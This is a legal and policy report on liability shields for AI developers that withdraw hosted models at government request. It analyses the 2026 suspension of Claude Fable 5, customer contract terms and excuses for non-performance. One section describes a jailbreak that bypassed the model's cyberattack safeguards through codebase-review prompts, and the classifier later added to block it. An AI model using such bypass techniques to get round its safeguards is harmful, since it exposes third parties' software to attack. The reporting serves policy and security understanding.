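# Liability shields for companies that comply with government emergency requests to withdraw an AI model

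## What a withdrawal request is and what a liability shield does

A liability shield is a legal rule that protects a company from claims over its cooperation with government. American lawmakers have shielded telephone companies that helped with surveillance, businesses that share information about cyberattacks, and contractors that run nuclear facilities. AI developers became plausible candidates for such protection in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5.

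In an emergency withdrawal request, government officials ask a developer to switch off a model within hours. Customers have paid for the model, and some have built products on it, so the developer may worry that they will sue if it agrees. It may then stall or insist on a formal order first, while any danger continues. A liability shield would remove that worry by protecting the developer from such lawsuits. It would also limit the ability of customers who lose money to recover it, so its drafters need to decide which claims it covers and what kind of government contact triggers it.

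In a withdrawal request, a government asks a developer to suspend, restrict or remove a deployed AI model, but the developer has no legal duty to comply. A withdrawal order requires the same action and is backed by legal authority and penalties.

### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Customers reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own software send queries to the model. The servers run the model for each answer, a step called inference. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, never leave the developer's servers (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so customers never hold a copy. If the developer stops inference, all customers lose access at once.

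*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the available steps into five groups: blocking particular users, capping how often anyone can query the model, restricting a capability, prohibiting certain uses, and full shutdown, which is the bluntest. Developers can combine them. A company might cut off the general public but keep serving pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, or filter out answers about pathogens and leave other answers unchanged.

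The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, covers much the same range of measures. It would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very large AI system to keep the technical means to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider less severe measures, including throttling, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system.

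The choice of measure affects how many people have a reason to sue. A customer whose queries run slowly has a smaller grievance than one whose product has stopped working, and the grievance of a customer who falls back to an older model is somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that all its other models would stay available. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the company argued in October for narrow measures as a matter of policy, opposing mandatory kill switches for entire models and preferring to disable one misbehaving AI agent or cut off one customer. Narrow measures leave fewer potential claimants, though a customer who loses access while its competitors keep theirs may be angrier and better able to show a loss.

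Early withdrawals caused little disruption because hardly anything depended on the models yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither was available long enough for much else to be built on it. They expected companies to become less willing to pull models as customers built them into more applications, and warned that a shutdown in some industries could cause loss of life or serious economic harm.

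None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has published. The developer can take down its download page and its own hosted version, but it cannot turn off copies that others may already be running on their own hardware, which is why O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. In practice, a shield for withdrawals protects companies that host their models. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that reaching models outside US jurisdiction may require sanctions or other international remedies, and that restricting an American hosted model does nothing for security if the same capability is already available elsewhere. Users then move to models that no US authority can patch or switch off.

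### Four forms of government approach

An informal request may be no more than a phone call. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account Rozenshtein relays, the administration asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards or pull the model, and issued an order only after the company refused. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that companies and civil-society groups have discussed how to respond to requests to restrict what a hosted model can do. Such requests can leave little public record. Persuasion's commentary *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights* notes that technology companies publish figures on government demands for user data and on some content removals, but that these disclosures don't include requests to censor AI models. The lack of a record is a problem for a developer facing a lawsuit, who may have to prove what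 an official said and when.

A request backed by a threat looks similar on paper. The official has no power to compel the withdrawal, or chooses not to use it, but hints at other consequences, such as a lost contract, an investigation or a delayed licence. This kind of pressure is commonly called jawboning. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the association had plausibly alleged that a New York regulator violated the First Amendment by pressing insurers to drop it as a client. Threats can also be implicit. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. A company in that position might read a politely worded request three months later as a threat, but it is much less certain that a judge would.

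A withdrawal request may rest on a prior agreement in which the developer promised some form of cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest, based on voluntary agreements dating back to a 2024 memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute. Because the model had not yet been released, no customer lost a service they were already using. A promise to withdraw a deployed model would conflict with the developer's obligation to keep serving its customers, who could also ask why it hadn't disclosed that promise when it sold them the service. Agreements of this general kind are becoming more common, and outsiders can see little of them. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report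 malicious activity. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated these terms privately.

A formal order carries penalties. Under the House bill, the Secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes an AI system escaping its developer's control and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. No clause in the bill protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by its customers. Good-faith efforts to comply count only towards reducing the government's fines.

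Such orders remain mostly proposals. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. A California state report published in November 2026 recommends emergency halt orders that would take effect immediately, pending court review, but the legislature would first have to act, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Without a dedicated statute, officials rely on existing laws that may not apply, so what looks like an order may lack legal force. The Commerce Department used export-control law in June, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving users potential access to a model's outputs counts as the "release" of technology that the export rules govern.

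A court will want to know whether the company had a choice about withdrawing the model. Obeying a binding order can excuse a breach of contract, but complying with a request is a business decision whose costs the company may have to bear. A force majeure clause, which excuses non-performance caused by listed outside events, will often mention government orders but may not cover requests.

### Who could sue, and over what

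The developer's legal exposure has three main sources. Customers who paid for a year of access to a particular model and got a few days may bring claims that do not depend on a negotiated promise, such as claims under consumer-protection law. Business customers and partners may sue for breach of contract if the developer promised to keep a service running or to give notice before retiring it. Their largest demands would probably be for consequential damages, which cover losses that follow from the breach, such as a customer's lost profits, rather than the price paid. Antitrust claims may arise when several developers act together. If officials ask three competitors to pull similar models and the three discuss the timing, a customer or a smaller rival could claim that they agreed to restrict supply.

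The size of this exposure is uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes from the June episode that the authorities can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order without notice and "usually without contractual remedy" for the user. If so, contract claims are mostly weak already. But that conclusion concerns orders, and a developer that acts on a mere request may be more exposed. O'Brien and colleagues list legal risk, along with reputational and financial risk, among the disincentives to withdrawal. They recommend that developers state in their customer contracts that they may restrict or remove a model. A developer that does so has less need of a statutory shield.

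All of these claims arise from the model's withdrawal. Liability for harm that the model itself caused is a separate matter. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the developer for offering an unsafe product. If the hospital's scheduling software fails because the developer switched the model off, the hospital could also sue over the withdrawal. A shield for withdrawals should apply only to the second suit.

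Current proposals in Congress treat withdrawal and liability separately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and would separately let the government block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Neither the duty of care nor the House provision settles what happens to a company that switches off a model because officials asked.

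The two kinds of liability interact in a way that favours compliance. If a developer refuses a withdrawal request and the model then helps someone do serious damage, the victims' lawyers can point to a dated government warning that the company ignored. Anyone who argues that the risk of customers' suits deters withdrawal also has to count the risk of victims' suits if the model stays online. A badly drafted shield could weaken this incentive to comply. If it covered "any claim relating to" a withdrawn model, it would protect the developer from victims as well as customers, including for harm done before the withdrawal.

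### Kinds of shield

Shields differ in what happens to the lawsuit and in who ends up paying for the loss.

Immunity bars the claim itself, so the court must dismiss it and the customer bears the loss. Congress gave this protection in 2008 to telephone companies that had assisted government surveillance. It is the most valuable kind of protection for a defendant because it can end a case before the expensive stage in which each side must hand over its documents.

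An affirmative defence lets the claim proceed, and the company has to plead and prove that it meets the conditions. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilisation, provides such a defence to breach of contract claims if the company shows that the breach was predominantly the result of emergency action under a voluntary agreement that the government had approved. A company with a good affirmative defence may still spend years establishing it, and its general counsel will know that when deciding urgently whether to comply with a request.

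A good-faith reliance defence protects someone who reasonably believed that a government request was lawful. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy statute, gives a version of this defence to providers that disclose customers' data in good-faith reliance on a warrant or court order, even if the warrant later proves invalid. This kind of rule suits emergencies, when a company cannot research the government's authority before acting. Any dispute in court is then about what the company knew and whether its belief was reasonable, and a vague phone call from an official would be poor evidence that it was.

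An antitrust exemption lets competitors cooperate in specified ways without violating competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) does this for companies that share information about cyber threats, as the news site ArcaMax explains. An exemption limited to antitrust law would not protect a developer that acted alone and is sued for breach of contract.

With an indemnity, the government promises to pay what the company is held liable for. Customers can still sue, and those who win still collect. The US Department of Energy indemnifies its nuclear contractors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Indemnity moves the cost of a withdrawal to taxpayers, which seems fair if the public benefits, and it gives officials a reason to think before they ask. But US agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay unless a statute allows it, so an official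 making an emergency request is unlikely to be able to offer an indemnity.

### Protection before and after the event

Lawmakers can grant most of these protections in advance or after the fact. The 2015 Act grants protection in advance, so a company can read the conditions and take advice before deciding what to do. Only advance protection gives a developer certainty when it makes that decision. But legislators have to guess what the emergency will look like, and a company that departs from the conditions under pressure may not be covered. Advance protection can also lapse. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act.

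Retroactive immunity is enacted after the conduct it covers, often while suits are pending, as with the telephone companies in 2008. Legislators can then examine what the company did and what officials told it instead of guessing, but people who already have claims lose them. Retroactive immunity also cannot have sped up the company's original decision, except to the extent that the company acted in the hope of receiving it.

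## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic resisted a government request to withdraw Claude Fable 5, then obeyed an order to do so a few hours later. Commerce Department letters and Anthropic's posts document the order well. The evidence about the request comes mostly from unnamed officials and company insiders, whose accounts conflict.

### Launch and first alarm

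Anthropic had released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

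Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

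### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

An administration official told Axios that officials talked to Anthropic "for hours early Friday" and failed to persuade it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. On either account, this was still a withdrawal request, since officials threatened export controls during the afternoon but had not yet imposed any.

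The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still online. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm; Axios put it at about 5:30. According to Axios, the deadline was given by phone before the directive, which took effect immediately. Some later summaries instead treat the 90 minutes as the time the directive allowed for compliance.

Users kept their access for several more hours. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model still answered at 9:57 pm Eastern, but at 9:59 pm the script got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

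About nine hours passed between the 1 pm call and the cut-off, slightly more than half of them after the order arrived. A liability shield for companies that comply with requests could have affected only the hours before the order.

The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It did not explicitly order Anthropic to switch off either model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy that Bloomberg obtained.

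Those penalties made the letter an order rather than a request, but its legal basis was doubtful. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. A good-faith reliance defence is meant for companies that, like Anthropic on that Friday evening, can hardly wait for a court to settle such doubts before they respond.

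### The anonymous accounts of the request

In the government's best-known comment on the case, a senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The Atlantic Council repeats the quotation, but it is limited evidence that the company refused a request to withdraw the model, because "work with us" could mean taking the model down, fixing it or simply adopting a more cooperative tone.

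The official described hours of talks early on Friday, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. These accounts seem to conflict, but both could be true if the early talks were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat, or if the begging took place in the more than four hours between the 1 pm call and the letter.

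Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who described Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case to several officials in three phone calls. These accounts could all be true if Anthropic kept talking but would not take the model down.

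Sacks, on the government's side, spoke on the record. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix or pull the model, and accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". His statements make it fairly safe to conclude that officials made some request and that Anthropic did not grant it, but they are one side's account, from someone who had publicly attacked the company for months.

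It is also unclear whether a quick takedown would have satisfied the government. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that it would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* links that report to Anthropic's 2 June announcement that it had added 150 organisations to Glasswing.

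Within days of the withdrawal, the participants disagreed about what officials had asked for and when. A developer relying on a liability shield might have to prove both.

### Why Anthropic objected

Anthropic objected because it thought the danger was small. In its statement that Friday, it described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models but should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

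In its statement, Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It did not mention breach of contract or possible lawsuits.

The private accounts match the public one. Anthropic's source told Axios that company officials had called the jailbreak relatively simple and reproducible with other models. The administration's source remembered the company making the same argument more bluntly, saying that the jailbreak was "not a real issue". Administration officials complained to Axios about the company's overconfidence and "lack of seriousness". Nobody quoted by Axios or by Herrera and Nolan said that Anthropic had raised its customers' contracts as an obstacle.

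This evidence is limited because a company that feared lawsuits would have little reason to say so, since plaintiffs could use the admission. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep its newest product on sale, having recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. A liability shield would not have removed that motive, because lost sales hurt a company whether or not any customer sues. Judging by what is public, Anthropic resisted because it disagreed on the merits, and there is no sign that fear of customers' claims played a part.

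Anthropic later published its own tests to support its position. It reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, and that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared the report with, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

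### Cutting off more people than the directive covered

The directive restricted foreign nationals, and the export rules do not count US citizens or lawful residents as foreign nationals. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving those users, but it cut them off along with everyone else because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

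The law required Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals without a licence. The rest of the shutdown was Anthropic's choice of how to comply. A rule that excuses or protects a company for obeying an order may cover only what the order required, so the American lawyer could argue that no government act had prevented Anthropic from serving her, and that her loss came from a gap in the company's own systems.

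Anthropic would have a good answer, at least for the first night. It faced criminal penalties if it served the wrong person and could not sort its users in the time it had, so a court might well accept that a total shutdown was the only practical way to obey. This argument would weaken with time. After two weeks, a customer could ask why Anthropic had not restored access for Americans willing to prove their citizenship, and could point out that large business customers already know who their employees are. Anthropic might reply that such checks are slow to build and easy to cheat, and that one mistake could be a crime.

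Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. The next developer may get less sympathy if it has read such advice and done nothing, because it will find it harder to argue that a total shutdown was unavoidable. Anyone drafting a liability shield would have to decide whether it covers a company that reasonably goes further than officials asked.

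### The return of service

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 18 June a group of House members wrote to Lutnick, calling the directive a significant new application of export-control powers that raised questions for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

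The government first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter let Anthropic provide that model without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For a few days, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in limited use while Fable 5, the public version, remained offline.

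The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a notice that day, preserved by Willison (2026), the company promised to begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the cut-off. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the return, but its headline gives the length as two weeks.

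Some outlets reported that Fable 5 returned earlier. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), published on 24 June, claimed that Anthropic had brought it back the previous week with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had published a similar story, dating the return to about 18 June, but withdrew it on 22 June as unverified. Anthropic's own chronology doesn't include this return, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June would make little sense if Fable 5 had already returned. Only Mythos 5 was partially restored before 1 July.

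The end date is less clear for customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic restored the model first on its own website and platform, and on 30 June it promised these customers only that it would restore access "as quickly as possible".

Anthropic had also changed the product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer who had paid for the newer model would now get answers from the older one more often. A shield limited to the days of complete shutdown would not cover complaints about this change.

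When the model returned, Anthropic also committed to give government evaluators access to its most advanced models before release and to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate a jailbreak's severity, based partly on how much it adds to what attackers can already do and how easily they could use it. Anthropic promised to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe cases. It did not promise to take a model offline when officials ask, so the next emergency request could lead to the same argument.

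### Refunds and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds within days. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), which cites Forbes, the offer was for subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and who cancelled by 20 June. Under Anthropic's ordinary policy, payments are non-refundable unless its consumer terms or the law provide otherwise (*Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*).

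If the report is accurate, the offer was narrow. It gave a partial refund to people who had probably paid more to use Fable 5. It did nothing for customers who already had a plan before the launch, or for businesses whose products had stopped working. The deadline also fell eleven days before the model returned, so subscribers had to decide without knowing how long the suspension would last.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of each user's weekly limit. The company extended the period to 12 July after customers complained that it was too short, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026).

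On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that builds drafting software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to cancel the directive. It did not sue Anthropic. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Legion is an American company, but its software developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The directive itself barred these developers from using the model, while Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic had shut the model down for everyone.

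Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, and it sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the directive while the case went on. Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion used this claim to show that the government's action had harmed it, but if the claim is true, a customer might also argue that Anthropic broke the contract by withdrawing the model.

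Legion had practical reasons to sue the government rather than Anthropic. It wanted the model back, and only the government could lift the directive. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which fits the test for a preliminary injunction, where a plaintiff has to show harm that money could not repair later. A contract suit against Anthropic would have been mainly about money, and it would have been against a supplier that Legion's product depended on.

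*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after the controls ended. The court therefore did not rule on the directive or on Legion's contractual right. News Anyway had suggested that other Anthropic customers might also sue. The number of lawsuits would understate customers' discontent, because business customers can settle complaints privately through credits or better terms at renewal.

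### Requests that companies granted without an order

Anthropic had already granted one withdrawal request that spring. A few weeks before the Fable 5 launch, the government asked it to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The Washington Post reported that officials suspected a South Korean telecoms firm of having ties to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

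Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a free choice. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls at the time, while the source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked access without any such threat. Agreeing would have been easier than in the Fable 5 case, because the request involved one customer in a restricted programme and Anthropic lost little by complying. The customer, however, had an obvious grievance, because it lost a security tool that other organisations kept, over a suspicion that it may have had no chance to answer.

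OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in the same month is the other known case of cooperation without an order. OpenAI went along with government reviews of the model but called them unsustainable, according to Axios. Anthropic's complaint had been about the evidence instead. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. If that becomes the practice, more government requests will come before release, as the one for GPT-5.6 did.

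## Estimating what customers could claim

Most of what a customer could claim after a withdrawal depends on contracts the developer wrote, which determine when the developer may switch off a model, what excuses it from supplying one, and how much a customer can recover. Claims that arise outside any contract are harder to estimate, because the developer's limits on liability may not bind the people who bring them.

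### The standard terms

Anthropic's individual users have very little basis for a claim, and a subscriber who lost access to Fable 5 would struggle to identify a promise the company had broken. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow Anthropic to suspend or discontinue Claude "at any time without notice" and exclude liability for doing so. Anthropic says it will try to give notice, except in urgent situations such as "responding to legal requirements". It also does not guarantee that any particular feature will stay available.

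ChatGPT users have slightly more contractual protection. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company may suspend a user to comply with the law or because that user's own activity could cause harm. If it discontinues its services, it owes users advance notice and a refund for anything prepaid and unused. It is unclear whether this covers the loss of one model while ChatGPT keeps running. A subscriber could argue that she had paid for that model, and OpenAI could reply that "Services" means ChatGPT as a whole.

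Businesses, including those that use an API, accept different terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* permit customers to use its services but do not promise any particular model. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service. It may also do so if the service is at risk or under attack, a customer misuses it, the cost of supplying it rises materially, or Anthropic loses a vendor it depends on. Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension on any of these grounds.

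That list does not include a withdrawal request with no legal basis. Anthropic might argue that a jailbreak is an attack on its service, but a customer could reply that the danger was to other people's software. If the customer won, Anthropic would lose its complete release from liability but keep the other limits in the contract. Anthropic can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so a customer would struggle to claim for losses after that period.

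Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Customers may have planned around that promise, but to sue on it they would first have to show that the documentation is part of the contract, because the commercial terms limit the agreement to the terms themselves and the documents they incorporate.

OpenAI's services agreement for businesses contains a firmer promise that OpenAI "will deliver the Services" for the agreed term. OpenAI also warrants that the services will materially match its documentation, so a customer could point to a page that lists the withdrawn model. OpenAI may suspend access when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or to deal with a "Security Emergency". The agreement defines that emergency as dangerous use by the customer or the customer's own users, so it doesn't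 cover withdrawing a model because people unconnected to the customer can misuse it.

OpenAI's terms used to give it broader grounds for suspending access. A November 2023 version of its *Business Terms* let it do so to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or any third party. That wording would have covered most withdrawal requests based on a real danger, and a developer could adopt something similar without new legislation from Congress. The narrower definition comes from the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms, summarises three similar grounds for suspension in the January 2026 version on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*.

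Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini models to businesses, promises the longest notice. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, it must give customers 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or a material function. But a 19-day suspension would probably not count as discontinuation, and ConductAtlas lists four kinds of circumstances in which Google may suspend a customer immediately.

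Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* also sets an uptime target, 99.5%, and gives customers credits against their bills if Google misses it. In a 30-day month, that target allows 3.6 hours of downtime, and a 19-day outage would reduce uptime to about 37%. However, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers related AI services, makes credits the "sole and exclusive remedy" for missed uptime. These credits differ from the "service credits" in OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), which include money that customers have paid in advance.

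| Contract | Suspension and notice | Uptime promise | Wording on government action | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Any time, without notice | None | "Legal requirements" may rule out notice | Greater of six months' fees and $100 |
| OpenAI, consumer | Listed grounds; notice and refund if it discontinues services | None | May suspend a user to comply with the law | Greater of 12 months' fees and $100 |
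| Anthropic, business and API | Listed grounds; 30 days' notice to end the contract without cause | None | May suspend if the law prohibits supply; general force majeure clause | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, business and API | Listed grounds; reasonable efforts to notify | None in the standard agreement | May suspend if the law requires it; force majeure clause names "governmental action" | 12 months' fees |
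| ConductAtlas on Google Cloud | Immediate on four grounds; 12 months' notice to discontinue | 99.5% for Gemini inference | Has a force majeure clause | Greater of 12 months' fees and $25,000 |

All five contracts also exclude consequential damages, so a company whose product fails when the model is withdrawn cannot recover its lost sales. Anthropic's commercial terms further exclude the cost of buying a substitute, which would otherwise be one of the most obvious losses for a customer to claim.

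OpenAI's liability limits for business customers do not apply to gross negligence or "willful misconduct". A customer could argue that deliberately switching off a paid service is wilful, but two rulings weaken that argument. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court read a similar exception to cover only truly harmful conduct, and refused to apply it to a party that broke a contract out of economic self-interest. California law governs OpenAI's American contracts, and the state's Supreme Court made a comparable distinction in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025). Under that ruling, a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. Such limits would probably still protect a developer that withdrew a model over a security warning.

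### What signed contracts and cloud resellers add

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which usually override the standard ones. In OpenAI's agreement, the signed order form prevails over the standard terms where they conflict. A bank or a hospital group might have used the order form to obtain an uptime guarantee, a higher liability cap, or a right to recover certain losses that the standard terms exclude. These contracts are private, so nobody outside the company can estimate its exposure with much confidence.

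Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from Google Cloud's master agreements that requires Google to give 36 months' notice before discontinuing a "Key Service", unless it provides a materially similar replacement. A developer that had signed such a clause would want to call its older model a materially similar replacement, which would be awkward if it had advertised the new model as far better at launch. In a master agreement for public-sector customers who buy through a reseller, Google Cloud agrees to provide the services ordered, including the agreed service levels.

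Cloud resellers also add possible defendants. Customers using Claude through Google's Vertex AI platform had a direct contract with Anthropic under its terms for that service (Anthropic, 2024). Such a customer could have claims against both the developer and the cloud company for the same outage. The cloud company might then try to recover its own losses from the developer under their unpublished contract.

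### When a government order excuses the developer

American contract law excuses a party if a government order prevents it from performing. Courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by judges, academics and practitioners. Its section 264 covers performance that becomes impracticable because a party has "to comply with a domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order". The party is not excused if it was at fault or if the contract placed the risk on it.

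The order does not have to be valid, which matters because the June letter's legal basis was doubtful. But the official comment to section 264 asks the party to try in good faith, where appropriate, to avoid the order. Mondaq (2026) notes that Anthropic worked with the government to resolve its concerns and did not challenge the controls in court. A customer might argue that Anthropic should have sued. Anthropic could answer that the talks ended the controls in 18 days and that few lawsuits are resolved that quickly.

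Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, sets a similar rule for sellers of goods. It excuses late delivery or non-delivery caused by good-faith compliance with a government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". The seller must promptly notify its customers and divide whatever it can still supply fairly among them. Access to a hosted model is probably a service, so a court might apply the section only by analogy. Under the drafters' comments, a seller loses the excuse if it causes the government's action or colludes in bringing it about, as a nervous developer might try to do.

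A developer that responds to an official's phone call by asking for an order is therefore taking a small risk. Asking officials to state their authority is ordinary caution, and a court would be unlikely to call it collusion. The risk grows if the developer helps draft the order, or if its emails show that it wanted one mainly to escape unprofitable contracts.

A government order excuses a company from its contract only to the extent that the order hinders performance. During the pandemic, a Chicago restaurant stopped paying rent after the governor of Illinois banned dining on the premises. Its lease excused it when "governmental action" hindered performance. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a bankruptcy court still made it pay a quarter of the rent, because it could have used a quarter of its space to sell takeaway meals. By the same reasoning, Anthropic may have been excused only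 partly or temporarily from its obligations to American customers in June.

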